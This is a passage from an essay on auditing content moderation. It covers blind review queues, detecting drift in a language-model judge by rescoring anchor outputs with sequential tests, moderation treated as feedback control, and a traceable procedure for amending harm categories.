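Reviewers should not know which posts the system flagged. If they see the flag, they may agree with it by default, and the audit then measures the system against itself. Mixing flagged and unflagged posts in one queue solves this. The proportion of clear violations in the queue should stay the same from month to month, since people's standards can shift when clear cases become rare.

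### When the measure moves

Even a careful audit depends on reviewers, whose standards can change. For example, Instagram's reported nudity rose by about half in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Relabelling old samples can test such an explanation. If reviewers originally found 65 violations in 100,000 views from before the change, and retrained reviewers find 100 in the same views, the new labelling accounts for the whole rise. Meta also uses AI to help measure prevalence, and the same test would show how much this affects the figures.

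*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a continuous version for companies that use one language model to judge the output of another system. If the scores fall, either the system has become worse or the judge has become stricter, perhaps because its developer quietly updated it. The method uses "anchors", which are old outputs with fixed human scores. After every few new outputs, the current judge rescores one of the anchors. Changes to the system can't affect these scores, so if they move away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

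Constant checking raises the risk of a false alarm, because a standard test with a 5% risk carries that risk each time it is used. On Li's data, repeating such a test after every anchor gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead treats the evidence as a series of bets that starts with a stake of $1. The bets pay off if the judge has changed and are fair if it hasn't. Fair bets have at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. Li runs ten series at once, one for each direction of change in five qualities of an answer, and sounds the alarm when any of them reaches $100, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

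In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth output, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth output, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of text.

A stricter judge is a harder test because it also lowers the system's scores, which can set off the system's alarm. Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchors' alarm comes first or follows within a set number of outputs. When Li told the judge to score more strictly and set that number to 300, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. If the system has become worse at the same time, the rule still identifies only the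 judge, so the owner has to correct the judge and then check the system again.

Li did not test moderation, but the design should suit it, with posts from the reference set as the anchors. It could also work with human judges, provided they don't recognise the old posts. A change limited to one subject is harder to detect. If a judge became stricter only about war videos in Arabic, the average over 200 mixed anchors would barely change. People also have to rescore the anchors from time to time, because when their idea of a good answer changes, the judge may move away from the old human scores because those scores are out of date.

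### Who sets the target

If an owner can measure harm continuously, a system could adjust itself in response. Tessa and colleagues propose treating moderation as feedback control, the method a thermostat uses to keep a room at a chosen temperature. The system measures each quantity that matters on the platform, compares it with a reference value, and chooses the responses it expects to bring the two closer.

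The simulation covered 10,000 users over 100 time steps. The target for harm was well below its unmoderated level, while the targets for activity and engagement were their unmoderated levels. The loss was the sum of the squared distances from these three targets, so lower was better. The best controller had a loss of 0.061. A system that matched each response to the harmfulness of the post, regardless of the state of the platform, had a loss of 0.315, and one that removed everything above a fixed threshold had 0.645. The best controller intervened more often than either but used milder responses. It had an advantage, though, because its actions were selected to reduce the same kind of loss used to rank the systems, and it was given each action's average effect in advance.

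One of the simpler systems in the comparison is more relevant to drift. It could only remove posts, but it lowered its threshold whenever harm exceeded the reference value and raised it when harm fell below. Its loss was 0.589, little better than the fixed threshold's. In such a system, the boundary moves at every step without anyone deciding that particular posts belong in the category. If the reference value were zero, any harm would lower the threshold, and it would keep falling until the system removed nearly everything.

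A controller of this kind also reacts to changes in its judges. When Instagram's nudity figures rose in late 2025, it would have removed more posts, although Meta traced the rise to the labelling.

Under the proposal, the most important decision is which reference values to set and how much weight to give each. Tessa and colleagues say that their work doesn't determine what platforms or society should aim for. In practice the platform would choose, and it earns money from activity and engagement. A government might prefer a very low value for harm. Publishing the values and weights would at least let outsiders see them and argue about them. A more cautious design would let the controller choose between labels and reduced visibility by itself, but require a person to approve any change to the threshold for removal.

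### Changing the category on purpose

The main objection to these precautions is that a category that never changes goes out of date. Closed lists omit new drugs, conservative concepts miss new scams, and classifiers usually miss more abuse as they age if nobody retrains them. An owner who makes every change difficult may end up with a stable category that no longer serves its purpose.

Deliberate changes should be easy to propose and trace. Each amendment should carry a date, the approver's name and a reason, and the owner should test it on old cases before it takes effect. Suppose a bank extends its definition of fraud to cover calls that use an AI copy of a relative's voice. It runs the old and new versions on 1,000 reference cases, and 14 verdicts change. Nine are calls the bank meant to cover, but five are from customers with speech impairments who use synthetic voices. The bank adds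 an exception, runs the test again and records both results. Anthropic did much of this when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. It published a dated announcement, gave its reasons and tested the retrained model.

An amendment also changes some correct answers in the reference set. The owner should relabel those cases but keep the old labels beside the new ones, so that anyone running later tests can distinguish the intended change from unintended ones. The owner should also add new cases without replacing the old ones, and state in the amendment whether it applies to actions taken before its date, since nobody could have followed a rule that did not yet exist.

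This procedure takes time, and some threats need a faster response. For these, the owner can use a temporary extension with an end date and complete the full procedure before the extension expires.

Even under a careful procedure, a category can grow a lot through small changes that each have a good reason. The owner should therefore compare every new version with the original as well as with the previous one. If ten amendments each add 1% of the reference cases to the category, no single change will look alarming, but the comparison with the original will show that the system now flags an additional 10% of those cases.
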